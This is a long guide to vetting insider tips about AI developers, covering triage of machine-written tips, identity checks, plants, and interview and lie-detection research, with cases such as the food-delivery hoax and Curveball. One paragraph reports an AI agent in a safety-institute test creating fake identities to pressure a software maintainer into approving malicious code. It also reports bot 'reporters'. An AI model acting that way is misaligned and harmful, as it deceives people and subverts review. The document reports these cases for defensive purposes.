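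Retelling does damage information. Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025), in *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, had people listen to economic forecasts and pass them on in voice messages. The messages preserved the forecasts much better than the information about how reliable they were. So if the engineer writes that a colleague said the test wasn't finished, the colleague may have said "I don't think it was". Second-hand reports can point to real problems more often than first-hand ones and still get the details wrong. A recipient should keep them in the queue and ask the engineer how the colleague knew and how sure they sounded. Welch and Stubben themselves advise against acting decisively on a second-hand report alone.

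Figures on anonymous reports come from NAVEX, which sells hotline systems and also supplied Stubben and Welch's data. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports to 4,052 organisations in 2025. The median organisation confirmed 50% of its named reports and 34% of its anonymous ones. NAVEX counts partly correct reports as confirmed and leaves out cases that ended for lack of information. Anonymous reports probably end that way more often, because investigators can't easily ask follow-up questions, so the real gap may be wider. A recipient who ignored anonymous messages would still miss many true reports.

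None of these figures can be used as the probability that the engineer is right. In an earlier analysis of the hotline data, *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) classed 54.9% of the reports as personnel matters such as harassment, and they couldn't read the text of any report. The accused company also decides what counts as confirmed. In NAVEX's data, companies confirmed 69% of reports about product quality and safety but only 16% of those about retaliation, where they're judging how their own managers treated a complainant. The confirmation rate for accounting reports fell from 61% to 46% in a single year, and reporters are unlikely to have become that much less accurate.

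### When machines write the tips

Suppose a recipient gets 200 tips a month (all numbers here are invented). Each tip takes 15 minutes to read, and 40 of them look good enough for a four-hour check. Then someone sends 100 more tips written by a language model, all good enough to pass the first reading.

| Work | Ordinary month | With 100 machine-written tips |
|---|---|---|
| First reading, 15 minutes each | 200 tips, 50 hours | 300 tips, 75 hours |
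| Longer check, 4 hours each | 40 tips, 160 hours | 140 tips, 560 hours |
| Total | 210 hours | 635 hours |

The number of tips has grown by half, but the work has tripled. If the recipient still has only the original 210 hours, reading all the tips takes 75 hours and leaves time for about 33 checks. If the recipient picked those at random from the 140 candidates, human-written tips would get nine or ten checks, down from 40.

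Beri and Baker argue that the number of false tips matters little for whether companies obey the law, as long as few of them succeed. In this example, false tips do harm even if none succeeds, because they use up the screeners' hours. A company that wanted to bury one real report could send false tips at very little cost. A sender can also attach forged evidence, as the author of an AI-generated hoax about a food-delivery company did.

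The recipient could spend half an hour comparing each tip with the public record before starting the four-hour check. If this removed 80 of the machine-written tips and four of the others, checking the month's tips would take 369 hours, still far more than 210. The four lost tips could include one from an engineer who misremembered the release date or described something that left no public trace.

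Asking every sender a question and waiting for an answer takes even less work. But only 31% of anonymous reporters in NAVEX's data returned to their report, so the recipient could lose most of its anonymous sources, while an automated sender can answer immediately. Requiring a real name would exclude all anonymous sources. Requiring a document would exclude engineers who copied nothing on a lawyer's advice, and would push others to copy files they should leave alone.

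Filtering out tips that sound machine-written is a particularly bad idea here, because it would exclude insiders who followed AIWI's advice to disguise their style with a language model. Taking tips only through lawyers or support organisations would keep out most of the junk, but it would also exclude people who can't find a lawyer or are afraid to call one.

Grouping similar messages does less harm. It would work well for the SEC's two prolific senders, but less well for someone who uses a new address and new wording every time. Three colleagues who separately report the same unfinished test may each be a witness, but grouping could make them look like one person writing three times. The recipient should therefore read one message in each group carefully and skim the others for anything it lacks.

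Whatever the recipient changes, it should pick two discarded tips at random each month and give each the full four-hour check, to find out what it's missing. This takes eight hours a month. If one in ten discarded tips deserved a full check, 24 random checks over a year would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one.

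## Confirming identity and recognising impostors and plants

Suppose the engineer's message passes the first checks. The safety framework requires the biological-weapons test before release, and the system card doesn't mention it. The claim is now worth investigating further, but the recipient still doesn't know who sent the message. Anyone could have noticed the gap between these two public documents and posed as an engineer to explain it.

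The recipient has to confirm that the person works at the company and that their job gave them access to news of the test. A picture of a staff badge is the obvious proof to ask for, but it is weak evidence, as a hoaxer showed in January 2026.

### The food-delivery hoax

At the start of that month, a new Reddit account named "Trowaway_whistleblow" accused an unnamed food-delivery app of cheating its customers and drivers. The writer, who claimed to be a software engineer at the company, said it slowed ordinary deliveries to make priority ones look faster. He said it also gave drivers a "desperation score" and hid the better-paid orders from those who accepted anything. He said he was posting from a public library on a throwaway laptop, and signed off with "I'm drunk and I'm angry" (Pringle, 2026, *DoorDash’s CEO blasts ‘appalling’ claim*).

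The post got 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it got more than 36 million views on X. Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, was about to return from a holiday and wanted a scoop. He describes what followed in Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*.

Newton messaged the man through Reddit, gave him a Signal contact and got a reply nine minutes later. The man said other news organisations wanted more personal information than he would risk, and offered a photo of his employee tag with the name blurred. He sent what looked like an Uber Eats badge, which Newton found plausible. Newton asked for anything else that would support the story. The man said he was afraid of getting caught, but a few minutes later he agreed to look for more.

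The next morning he sent an 18-page document called "AllocNet-T: High-Dimensional Temporal Supply State Modeling", marked "Confidential" on every page. It was supposedly from a "Marketplace Dynamics Group" at Uber and described, with charts and formulas, the system behind the desperation score. It also supported every other claim in the post, including ones unrelated to the score. Near the end, it proposed listening to drivers through their phones for crying or arguments and adjusting their pay offers accordingly. Newton admits that it fooled him at first, because it looked like many AI papers he had read and he lacked the technical knowledge to see that it was nonsense.

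The man then said he had shared the document with other reporters, and asked when Newton would publish. Newton asked whether any current or former colleague could help him understand it. "Not really," the man replied. Now suspicious, Newton uploaded the badge to Gemini, Google's AI model, which can detect SynthID, a watermark that Google embeds in images its AI produces. According to Gemini, Google's AI had made or edited most or all of the picture. When Newton said he would need a name and a LinkedIn profile, the man wrote "Thats ok. Bye" and deleted his Signal account a few hours later.

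Newton also showed the document to a former engineer at a ride-hailing company, who pointed out various mistakes. The engineer said that such companies run experiments and describe the findings in narrow documents, and that they don't write down sinister plans for exploiting workers and evading regulators.

Newton did not detect the forgery by reading the report, and most recipients would not either. He says for most of his career he would have found such a report highly credible, largely because it would have taken so long to put together. A forger can now produce the report in minutes and the badge in seconds.

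The watermark check worked, but Newton was lucky that the man had used Google's image generator. Gemini would probably have found nothing in an image from another company's tool, and a recipient who took that as evidence the image was real would have been worse off than without the check. The former engineer's reading was more reliable because it didn't depend on which tool the forger had used. Anyone who expects to hear from AI insiders should get to know a few former safety testers from large developers before a doubtful document arrives.

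Some of the other clues were weaker than they seemed. Readers noticed that the post was in much better English than the man's replies to comments. But a genuine engineer who followed AIWI's advice to disguise their style in the post, then forgot to do it in the replies, would leave the same pattern. A genuine insider might also refuse to name colleagues to protect them. Uber Eats and DoorDash both denied that the post was about them, but this was weak evidence too, since a guilty company would say the same.

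Newton asked for a name only at the end, and the man left at once. Asking before opening the document would have saved some time, but a frightened insider might have left too. A recipient therefore needs ways to confirm a source without asking for a name.

### From a badge to a meeting

Nobody seems to have measured how well identity checks work on AI insiders, so a recipient has to reason from cases like Newton's. The usual checks range from a badge, roughly the weakest, to a meeting, roughly the strongest.

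A picture of a badge or an internal page doesn't prove that the sender works at the company. It may be fake, and even a real badge may belong to someone else or to a former employee. The picture can also expose a genuine source, because it may show a staff number or a photo, and software can sometimes recover blurred text. It's usually better not to ask for one. If the source sends one anyway, the recipient should store it as carefully as the source's name.

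Public traces are somewhat better evidence. A LinkedIn profile, a list of contributors to a system card or an old conference talk can show that the company employs someone with that name and job, but not that this person wrote the message, since anyone can take a name from a public page. Inventing a person has also become easier. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots*, reported that Movchan Agency pitched stories to journalists through a roster of invented publicists, some of them with AI-generated faces. Older records are harder to fake, so a 2022 paper with three co-authors is much stronger evidence than a profile created last month. The recipient should check these records without sending a LinkedIn connection request, which the source's colleagues might see, or calling the company's switchboard, which could start a leak investigation.

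The recipient can also ask about something an outsider is unlikely to know, such as what staff call the weekly meeting about releases or how a tester books computing time. Mundane details work best because articles rarely mention them. A correct answer shows familiarity with the company but doesn't prove that the person still works there, because former staff know these things too, and an impostor can get some of them from a former employee's posts or a leaked handbook. A wrong answer isn't conclusive either, since teams at a large company may do things differently.

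Someone also has to check the source's answers. A former employee can do this, but only if the recipient asks in general terms and never mentions that there is a source. The questions also put the source at risk, because each answer narrows down which team they work on. Asking without giving away the answer takes interview technique.

Control of a known account ties the sender to a particular person. Suppose the sender claims to be an engineer who put a personal email address on a research paper two years ago. The recipient emails a random word to that address, in a message that could pass for a newsletter, and asks the sender to repeat it over Signal. A sender who answers correctly can read both accounts. The test shouldn't use a work account or ask for a public post that colleagues might notice.

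A sender's displayed name doesn't show that they control anything belonging to the person they claim to be. Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) describes fraudulent emails that reached more than 2,000 organisations in three days in April under the names "Anthropic Teams" and "Anthropic PBC". The campaign collected passwords and access tokens, so a thief may also be using a genuine account. Passing a second check, such as a question about something the owner of the two accounts did years ago, makes that less likely.

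If a trusted intermediary confirms who the source is, the recipient may not need to learn the name. For example, a lawyer or support organisation could look at an engineer's contract and a recent payslip, then tell the recipient that the person works on safety testing. This probably exposes the source less than any other good check, and a recipient who never had the name can't leak it or hand it to a court. But some lawyers will have believed their client without examining any documents, so the recipient should ask what the lawyer saw. Because an impostor could also pose as the lawyer, the recipient should find the lawyer in the public register and call the number listed there, rather than any number in the message.

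A meeting lets the recipient compare the source's face with an identity document and old public photographs, and ask follow-up questions that the source has no time to research. Meeting in person is a stronger check than a video call, where software can imitate a face and voice. It is also the most dangerous check for a genuine source, who may pass cameras, carry a phone that records its location, or run into a colleague. Confirming identity doesn't rule out a plant, who can bring a genuine driving licence.

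The strongest check therefore isn't always the right one to start with. A lawyer's word or a repeated code word is enough for a recipient who is only deciding whether to interview the engineer, but a newspaper editor about to print "an employee says" may reasonably insist on more.

All six checks mainly confirm identity, and an engineer who passes them all might work on the company's billing system and have had no access to information about the test. To confirm access, the recipient needs to know which team the person was on, when they were on it, and how news of the test reached that team. The dates are particularly useful because someone who left in January can describe the testing team accurately but have no first-hand knowledge of a test in March.

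### When the source stays anonymous

Some sources won't tell anyone their name. These sources are anonymous, unlike confidential sources, whose names the recipient knows but keeps secret. Anonymous sources are harder to use, but the recipient still has several options.

The recipient can at least make sure it's always talking to the same person. The source picks a phrase in the first exchange and repeats it if they change accounts. The recipient can then follow the source's track record over time. If the source describes an undisclosed detail of a developer's testing and the developer publishes it a month later, the source probably had access. The detail should be harmless, which rules out an unannounced release date. A good track record is still only moderate evidence, since a patient plant could build one too.

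Partial answers are also useful. An engineer who won't name their team may be willing to say whether they saw the test's status themselves or heard about it from someone else. If they want to stay anonymous to the recipient, the recipient can suggest that they identify themselves to a lawyer, who would confirm their job and nothing else.

An anonymous message is often most useful as a pointer to evidence that doesn't depend on the sender. A regulator that learns which log records the end of the test can demand that log from the company without knowing who mentioned it. A journalist can ask the company for the completion date. Until someone has confirmed the sender's job, neither can honestly attribute the claim to "an employee", only to "a person who says they work there".

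### A false accuser at the Washington Post

On 9 November 2017 the Washington Post published allegations that Roy Moore, a Republican candidate for the US Senate, had pursued teenage girls when he was in his thirties. Early the next morning Beth Reinhard, one of the reporters, received an email from someone calling herself "Lindsay James", who said she "might know something" and needed to stay safe. The Post later reported on the approach in an article that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *Woman approached Washington Post with false tale about Roy Moore* (2017).

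The woman didn't trust the phone and wanted to be sure Reinhard could protect her. When Reinhard asked for more background before a meeting, she said her real name was Jaime Phillips. They met in a Virginia shopping mall, where Phillips claimed that Moore had made her pregnant when she was 15. She repeatedly asked Reinhard to guarantee that Moore would lose the election if she came forward. Reinhard said she couldn't predict the effect, explained that the Post would have to check the story, and asked for documents. Phillips complained that Reinhard hadn't convinced her and asked for a different reporter.

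Phillips had said she lived in Alabama for only one summer as a teenager, but her mobile number had an Alabama area code. She had also said she worked for NFM Lending in Westchester County, New York, but the company told Reinhard that nobody by that name worked there. Then Alice Crites, a researcher at the Post, found a fundraising page from May on which a Jaime Phillips announced that she was moving to New York for a job in "the conservative media movement". The name is fairly common, but one of the two donors listed had the same name as Phillips's daughter.

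Stephanie McCrummen, the second reporter, took a printout of the page to the next meeting, while two Post videographers sat unnoticed at an adjacent table. Phillips produced a Georgia driving licence when asked for identification. When asked about the page, she said a job with the Daily Caller, a conservative news site, had fallen through, and named an interviewer who turned out not to work there. The following Monday, Post reporters watched her walk into the office of Project Veritas, a group that uses cover stories and hidden cameras against the media and left-leaning organisations. The Post then published her off-the-record remarks because it judged that she had obtained the agreement in bad faith.

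Phillips would have passed most identity checks. She gave her real name, showed a licence and came to two meetings. The job she described was also partly real. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Endeavor to infiltrate Washington Post dates back months* (2017), the Post's follow-up, reports that NFM Lending's Maryland business had employed her until the summer of 2016. The Post caught her by comparing what she said about her life with records that she hadn't thought to remove. The fundraising page was the most important evidence. The area code alone would have been weak evidence, since she could have had it for many reasons.

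The follow-up also shows that the false accusation was only part of the operation. Since July, Phillips had joined two dozen networking groups and signed up for 15 gatherings, often with a male companion. She used three names and three phone numbers with Post employees and asked them to introduce her to other journalists. She texted with one of them for five weeks. She had replaced her pro-Trump social media accounts with new ones full of liberal slogans, but the Post recovered the old posts from the Internet Archive and Google's cache.

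Project Veritas released secret recordings of Post journalists chatting at colleagues' farewell parties, so it got some material even though the newspaper never believed the accusation. Reinhard and McCrummen gave it little to use because they refused to promise that a story would defeat Moore.

Someone who receives information about an AI developer can copy most of what the Post did, except calling the employer. The Post's call to NFM Lending put nobody at risk, but asking an AI company whether it employs a particular safety tester could end that tester's career. Archived web pages, old papers and conference programmes are safer places to check.

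### Curveball

The Post's reporters could act on their doubts because they were also doing the checking. American intelligence agencies relied on an Iraqi code-named Curveball for much longer, partly because the people who doubted him weren't the ones using his claims.

Curveball was a chemical engineer who told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile factories. The service refused to let the Americans question him directly, but it passed his statements to Defense HUMINT, the Pentagon's human intelligence service, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. In October 2002, relying largely on his word, US intelligence agencies told policymakers with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. Secretary of State Colin Powell used his claims at the United Nations on 5 February 2003, shortly before the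 US invaded Iraq. The CIA formally declared the reports fabricated in May 2004. The WMD Commission (2005), a panel led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, reconstructed what went wrong.

The warnings began in May 2000, when an American official met Curveball and noticed that he spoke excellent English, although the foreign service had said he spoke none, and that he appeared to have a hangover. By early 2001 the service was calling him "out of control" and couldn't find him. In April 2002 a second foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it was still inclined to believe much of what he said. A CIA division chief said that a representative of the first service told him over lunch that autumn that Curveball might be a fabricator, and added that the service would deny this if asked.

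Nobody had clear responsibility for checking the man himself. Defense HUMINT considered itself a "conduit" and left that to the analysts, who could judge only whether his reports were consistent and technically plausible, which they were. American contractors even replicated his design and found that it worked, but this did not show whether Iraq had built one. The October 2002 assessment called him "credible", apparently meaning that his reports were technically plausible, but readers would have taken it to mean that he was reliable.

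The analysts also explained away evidence against him. Satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the mobile factories used to enter and leave one site, but the analysts suggested that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to deceive them. When UN inspectors searched for years without finding mobile factories, the CIA treated this in a memorandum as a sign that the factories were well hidden, reasoning by which no search could have counted against him.

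His claims seemed to have support because the assessment cited multiple sources, but the other three had provided one report each. Defense HUMINT had issued a notice in May 2002 that one of the three was a fabricator, but it never recalled that man's report, and analysts were using it again by July.

The doubts grew weaker as they moved up the organisation. The division chief thought the lunchtime warning was "no big deal" because he assumed that the agencies had plenty of other evidence. At a meeting in December 2002, one of his officers argued that the supposed confirmation of Curveball's story showed only that he had been to the places he described. The officer added that Curveball could have learned some of the rest from public sources. A CIA weapons analyst defended Curveball, and the official who had called the meeting deferred to her as the "master" of the case. His written summary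 played down the objections.

Accounts differ on what senior officials heard after that. The division chief recalled warning the CIA's deputy director in person, but the deputy director told the commission that he remembered no such meeting. The commission found no evidence that the doubts reached Powell. The Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’* reports that shortly before the war, UN inspectors gathered evidence that disproved Curveball's account, and that the White House ignored it.

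After the invasion, investigators finally checked his access. His office had fired him in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began there. He claimed he was present at an accident that killed 12 workers in 1998, but travel records showed he was outside Iraq at the time. When CIA officers questioned him directly in March 2004, he couldn't or wouldn't explain the wall.

The nearest equivalent for someone receiving information about an AI developer is a support organisation that passes on an insider's story with a general assurance that the person is credible. The recipient should ask what that assurance is based on, and whether anyone has checked when the person worked at the company. Employment dates are much easier to check at an AI company in 2026 than they were in Saddam Hussein's Iraq. Any doubts a colleague has should go in the same file as the claim, so that an editor or a minister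 sees them before using it.

### What a plant might want

Curveball was a fabricator, but probably not a plant. The CIA thought he wanted asylum, and investigators found no sign that anyone had sent him. But the CIA concluded that the Iraqi National Congress, an opposition group, was directing another defector, who reported a possible new nuclear facility in Iraq.

A plant may want to discredit the recipient, learn what it knows or who its sources are, or mislead it about a rival. Phillips's operation pursued the first two aims, and the defector fits the third. Plants behave somewhat differently depending on their aim, but frightened or angry sources can behave in the same ways.

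| Possible aim | Signs | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Discredit the recipient | The source pushes for quick publication, wants a promise about the result, or tries to draw out unguarded opinions | Someone risking a career wants to know that it will matter, and may expect the company to catch them soon |
| Learn what the recipient knows or who its sources are | The source asks who else has come forward, wants introductions, or keeps chatting without adding facts | A frightened person feels alone, or wants to know how earlier sources fared |
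| Mislead the recipient about a rival | The story suits a competitor or a political campaign, and the source is vague about any ties to it | AI researchers often change employers, and a true story can also suit a competitor |

The table omits evasiveness because it is consistent with all three aims and with most honest sources. As an invented example, suppose 90 in 100 plants and 60 in 100 genuine insiders would refuse to name a colleague. If one message in 20 comes from a plant, a refusal raises the probability that the source is a plant only from 5% to about 7%. A discovery like the fundraising page is far stronger evidence, because very few genuine sources would have such a page. The recipient should therefore spend its time looking for records that contradict the source's story and worry less about whether the source seems nervous.

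Some habits protect against an undetected plant without disadvantaging a genuine source. The recipient shouldn't discuss other sources with anyone, even to say that there are none. Questions can also reveal that other sources exist. If the engineer has mentioned only the biological-weapons test, asking "Did they skip the cyberattack test too?" suggests that someone else has reported it. Staff should also assume that the other person is recording, and avoid saying that they would love to see the company in trouble.

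There seems to be no publicly documented case of a plant posing as an AI insider to deceive an AI-safety organisation, or a journalist or regulator working on AI safety. This is only mildly reassuring, because a successful plant leaves no public record and a victim who discovers the deception may be too embarrassed to report it.

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, received an interview request from a "Michael Chen" at an online publication called The Wire by Acutus. Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* describes several warning signs: the email gave the article's full title in advance, framed the subject in a loaded way, offered only written questions and came from a generic address, and searches found no reporter of that name at the publication. Model Republic concluded that Chen was a bot, and linked the site to a firm working for Leading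 the Future, a political fund backed by the AI industry. The fund said that an outside vendor had used the site without its knowledge, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*. The impostor was a false journalist and the target an advocacy group, but a false insider could have asked Calvin many of the same questions.

Foreign governments may also be interested. On 1 October 2026, the security company Proofpoint published a report on TA419, a China-aligned group that, according to the report's title, "Impersonates its Way into US AI Policy Circles". Impostors can also be AI agents. In July 2026, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an AI agent created fake identities and used them to press a real software maintainer to approve malicious code, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

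In the invented case, the engineer won't give the recipient a name but agrees to let a lawyer confirm the job. The recipient finds the lawyer in the public register and calls. The lawyer has seen a contract and last month's payslip, and says that the engineer works on the team that maintains the safety-test software. That is enough to justify an interview, in which the recipient can ask whether the engineer saw the unfinished test or only heard about it.

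## Interviewing the source

An engineer who maintains a company's safety-test software could easily see that a test hadn't finished or misread a status page. The interview should establish what the engineer saw and why they concluded from it that the company broke its own policy.

The interviewer and the engineer can meet in person or talk over an encrypted call, with the engineer's lawyer present if the engineer wants. The interviewer first explains that "I don't know" is a useful answer and that the engineer should correct any mistakes in the questions. The engineer needn't name colleagues and shouldn't describe the contents of the biological-weapons test. Questions about grievances or rewards can wait until the end, when they are less likely to make the engineer defensive.

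### From a free account to a timeline

The interviewer begins with a broad request, such as "Tell me what happened with this release, starting from when you first noticed something", and listens without interrupting, even if the engineer wanders off topic. People who get interrupted soon learn to give short answers and wait for the next question. The interviewer's assumptions also influence this free account less than any other part of the interview. If the first question is "So the test was still running on 12 March?" and the engineer says yes, nobody can tell later whether the date came from the engineer's memory or from the question.

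The interviewer should then ask open questions that use the engineer's own words, such as "You mentioned a status page. What was on it?" Narrow questions should wait until the open ones stop producing new information. It's best not to offer two options ("Did the test crash, or did someone cancel it?") because the true answer may be neither.

The interviewer and the engineer then put the events in order, using fixed points such as the public release date or the engineer's first day back from leave. This often reveals gaps that are easy to miss in a fluent account. For example, an engineer who says the test "wasn't finished when we released" may have last checked it two days before the release, so it could have finished in that time.

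Finally, the interviewer goes back through every statement to ask whether the engineer saw it, heard it from someone or inferred it. People mix these without noticing. "They shipped it with the test two-thirds done because a competitor was about to launch" might combine a number from a status page, a date from a press release and a motive that somebody suggested. If the engineer heard something from a colleague, the interviewer asks for the colleague's role, the words they used and how sure they sounded. If the engineer inferred it, the interviewer asks what else could explain the same facts. The notes should keep the answers next to the statements, so that an editor who reads only the notes doesn't mistake a guess for an observation.

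### The cognitive interview

Much of this resembles the cognitive interview, which psychologists developed to help police question cooperative witnesses. *The effect of response modality on witness statements when using the self-administered interview* recounts that Geiselman and colleagues started with four instructions for the witness: to report everything, however trivial; to return mentally to the scene; to tell the events in a different order; and to describe them from another person's viewpoint. Fisher and Geiselman later added advice on building trust and communicating well.

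The engineer could start by recalling where they were sitting and why they had opened the status page. They could then recount events in reverse order, starting from the release. Describing events from someone else's viewpoint suits an insider less well, because asking what the release manager could see on their screen encourages guessing.

There is good evidence that cognitive interviews produce more information than ordinary ones. A meta-analysis of 42 studies, with nearly 2,500 interviewees, found that they increased the number of correct details by 0.87 standard deviations, so the average person in a cognitive interview recalled more correct details than about 80% of people in an ordinary one. Incorrect details also rose, by 0.28 standard deviations. The share of details that were correct was similar, at 85% in cognitive interviews and 82% in ordinary ones.

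The cognitive interview still leaves more errors to find. At those accuracy rates, if an ordinary interview produced 40 details and a cognitive interview produced 60, the first would contain about seven errors and the second about nine. A recipient who plans to publish one particular detail gains little from knowing that 85% of the details are right.

The figures may also be somewhat optimistic for AI insiders. Participants in such experiments typically watch a film or a staged event, while the engineer has to remember one look at a page they open every day and can easily confuse it with another day's.

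Sources who won't talk can answer in writing. The self-administered interview is a form with similar instructions that a witness completes alone, and a recipient could send a version through a secure inbox. Horry and colleagues (2020) note that it also tends to produce more correct and more incorrect details, and suggest that people lower their threshold for including details they're unsure of. The form should therefore ask how sure the person is of each important detail.

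A second interview can help too. Odinot, Memon and colleagues (2013), in *Are Two Interviews Better Than One?*, showed people a filmed event and gave them two cognitive interviews. The second produced new details with little loss of accuracy, though the number of errors rose. So if the engineer remembers something new next week, that is normal and no reason to suspect them of inventing it. The gain was smallest when the first interview took place a week after the event, which is a reason to hold the first interview soon.

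### Why demeanour is a poor guide

Researchers who pooled studies of 158 possible signs of lying found that most had no connection with lying and the rest generally had only a weak one. Interviewers still often form a feeling about whether a source was honest, and Levine (2018) notes that people everywhere believe, for example, that liars avoid eye contact.

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) gives the standard estimate of how well people detect lies. It combines the results of 206 papers and other documents in which 24,483 people judged whether 4,435 others were lying. The judges saw or heard a stranger briefly and had no special training or equipment. In a typical experiment half the statements were lies, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges were right 54% of the time, recognising 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies.

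Experimenters almost always use an even split of lies and truths, but few recipients will find that half their sources are lying. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), a reanalysis of the same data, examines the consequences of that even split. Suppose 10 of every 100 insiders are lying and an interviewer performs like Bond and DePaulo's average judge. The interviewer would judge about 40 of the 100 to be lying and be right about only five of them. An impression that someone is lying would therefore raise the probability that they are from 10% to only about 12%.

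Experience doesn't seem to make people better at detecting lies. Bond and DePaulo later looked for individuals who were unusually good at it. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports that the best scored about 75%, no better than the luckiest guesser would have, and that experienced people did no better than inexperienced ones. Another meta-analysis, of 108 studies, found that police officers and judges were no more accurate than students, and that confident people were no more accurate than unsure ones. A senior investigator's strong hunch about whether a source is lying therefore deserves no more weight than a junior colleague's.

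Teaching interviewers the right signs of lying probably won't help much. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) compared two explanations for why people detect lies poorly: they rely on the wrong signs, or liars give few useful ones. The second explained most of the poor performance.

Bond and DePaulo also found that people look more deceptive when they badly want to be believed, even if they're telling the truth. This is likely to affect an engineer who has risked a career to get in touch. The judges were better at detecting lies they could hear than lies they could only see, so an interviewer who agrees to a voice call to protect the source probably loses little.

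Interviews may still be useful despite these results. An interviewer can ask follow-up questions for two hours and compare the answers with a company's published documents, which the judges in these experiments couldn't do.

### Testing the content

An interviewer can test what a person says through the strategic use of evidence, holding back what they already know until the person has given an account. A liar who doesn't know about the evidence may contradict it, while an honest person usually has no reason to avoid it. The Washington Post's reporters did something similar when they let Jaime Phillips talk before showing her the fundraising page.

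Maria Hartwig, Pär Anders Granhag and colleagues tested the method in 2006 with 82 Swedish police trainees, who each questioned a volunteer. Some of the volunteers had taken a wallet as part of the experiment. About 85% of the trainees who had learned the method judged correctly whether their volunteer was lying, compared with 56% of the others. The difference is large, but many of the later supporting studies come from the same circle of researchers and also use staged crimes, in which the evidence is accurate because the experimenters arranged it. A recipient's evidence may be wrong, and even when it is accurate, an honest engineer with a poor memory for dates can contradict it.

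The recipient can still use a mild version. The system card doesn't mention the biological-weapons test, but the interviewer needn't reveal that at the start. If the engineer says the card lists the test as passed, the interviewer can explore that mistake, which could mean that the engineer hasn't read the card or has confused two models.

Galit Nahari, Aldert Vrij and Ronald Fisher developed the verifiability approach, which relies on liars' need to sound detailed without being caught. Liars tend to give details that nobody can check and to avoid checkable ones, such as a named witness or a recorded phone call. An interviewer can compare how many checkable details people give, ideally after warning them that someone will check. Experiments have generally found that honest people give more of these details, particularly after a warning. However, the method's developers ran many of the studies,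 independent results have been less consistent, and there is little evidence from real investigations.

For each important statement, it's worth asking the insider who else saw what happened and what record would show it, because the answers help the recipient decide where to look next. Scoring the insider's credibility on those answers would be a mistake, because honest engineers leave out colleagues' names to protect them, and a fabricator can cite an internal log that no outsider can open.

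A polygraph, which records physical reactions such as breathing and sweating, won't establish whether a source is telling the truth either. The US National Research Council concluded in 2003 that polygraph tests about a specific incident are clearly better than chance but far from perfect, and that they are too inaccurate for screening employees. Fear can produce the same reactions as lying. A recipient who asked a frightened engineer to take a polygraph would probably learn little and lose the engineer's cooperation.

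### When the source is honest and wrong

Lie detection, whether by a person or a machine, will not catch a mistake that the source sincerely believes. Insiders at AI companies have many chances to make such mistakes because the companies divide the work among teams and run many tests.

Different teams may maintain the testing software, run the biological tests, and decide when to release the model. The company may also have good reasons to limit biological results to a handful of people. An engineer may therefore mistake not having heard that a test finished for proof that it didn't. The interviewer can ask, "If the test had finished, how would you have found out?" Not having heard is meaningful only if the engineer would otherwise have been told, for example by an automatic message.

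The engineer may have missed the test because a contractor ran it on its own machines, a colleague restarted a failed run under another name, or it finished after the engineer last looked but before the release. Useful questions are "Does anyone run this test outside the system you can see?" and "When exactly did you last look?" The interviewer should also ask what the engineer means by "release", because a company may give a few customers access weeks before everyone else, and its safety framework may treat the two differently.

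Draft results can also mislead. A spreadsheet might show alarming scores that a colleague later traced to a fault in the marking software. A page might also be marked "in progress" until a manager signs off the result, long after the model has answered the last question. The best check is to ask the engineer what the same page shows for a test they know has finished. If last year's completed tests are still marked "in progress", the screenshot is weak evidence that this one was unfinished.

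Rumours are hard for insiders to recognise because they seem to come from everywhere. When an engineer says that "everyone knew" the company had skipped the test, the interviewer asks who told them first and how that person knew. Five colleagues may all have read the same message from someone who was guessing. If the engineer can't trace the story to anyone with direct knowledge, the recipient should record it as a rumour and use it only to decide what to ask next.

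It also helps to ask, "Suppose the company did nothing wrong. How would it explain this page?" A knowledgeable engineer may think of an explanation that the interviewer would not have considered, and the recipient can then check it before contacting the company. If the engineer can't think of one, that doesn't prove anything, since they may not know how the other teams work.

### How specialists questioned Mordechai Vanunu

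In 1986 The Sunday Times, a British newspaper, had a source whose claims most of its journalists couldn't judge. Mordechai Vanunu had worked for about nine years as a technician at Dimona, Israel's nuclear centre in the Negev desert. He said that Israel was making nuclear weapons in an underground factory there, and he had about 60 photographs he had secretly taken inside. The newspaper had already embarrassed itself by publishing forged Hitler diaries. In *The Vanunu I knew was naive, confused, an easy target*, Fallon, then the newspaper's acting editor, recalls wondering whether Vanunu was an Israeli spy, an Arab plant or a con man.

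The newspaper sent Peter Hounam, a reporter with a background in nuclear physics, to Sydney, where he questioned Vanunu for nearly two weeks. In *Andrew Neil on Peter Hounam*, Neil, the newspaper's editor, says that staff in London put the testimony to a leading nuclear expert and checked what Vanunu had said about his life in Israel before bringing him to Britain. The team then questioned him for nearly three more weeks in London. In Eurozine's *Mordechai Vanunu*, Hounam remembers him as candid about what he knew and what he didn't know as a technician.

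The newspaper then asked Frank Barnaby, a physicist who had worked at Britain's nuclear weapons research centre, to interview Vanunu and look for scientific flaws in his story. Barnaby found that Vanunu could describe the techniques in detail and give exact figures for how fast liquid flowed through the plant, according to The Sunday Times' *Revealed* (1986). Theodore Taylor, an American who had designed nuclear weapons, separately studied the photographs and a transcript. He said they left no doubt that Israel had been a nuclear weapons state for at least a decade.

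Barnaby's task was to find errors, which is a much better instruction for an expert than to judge whether a story sounds plausible. He could also ask for numbers that had to agree with one another. A fabricator can learn the name of a chemical process from a book, but would struggle to invent flow rates and concentrations that make sense when a physicist multiplies them.

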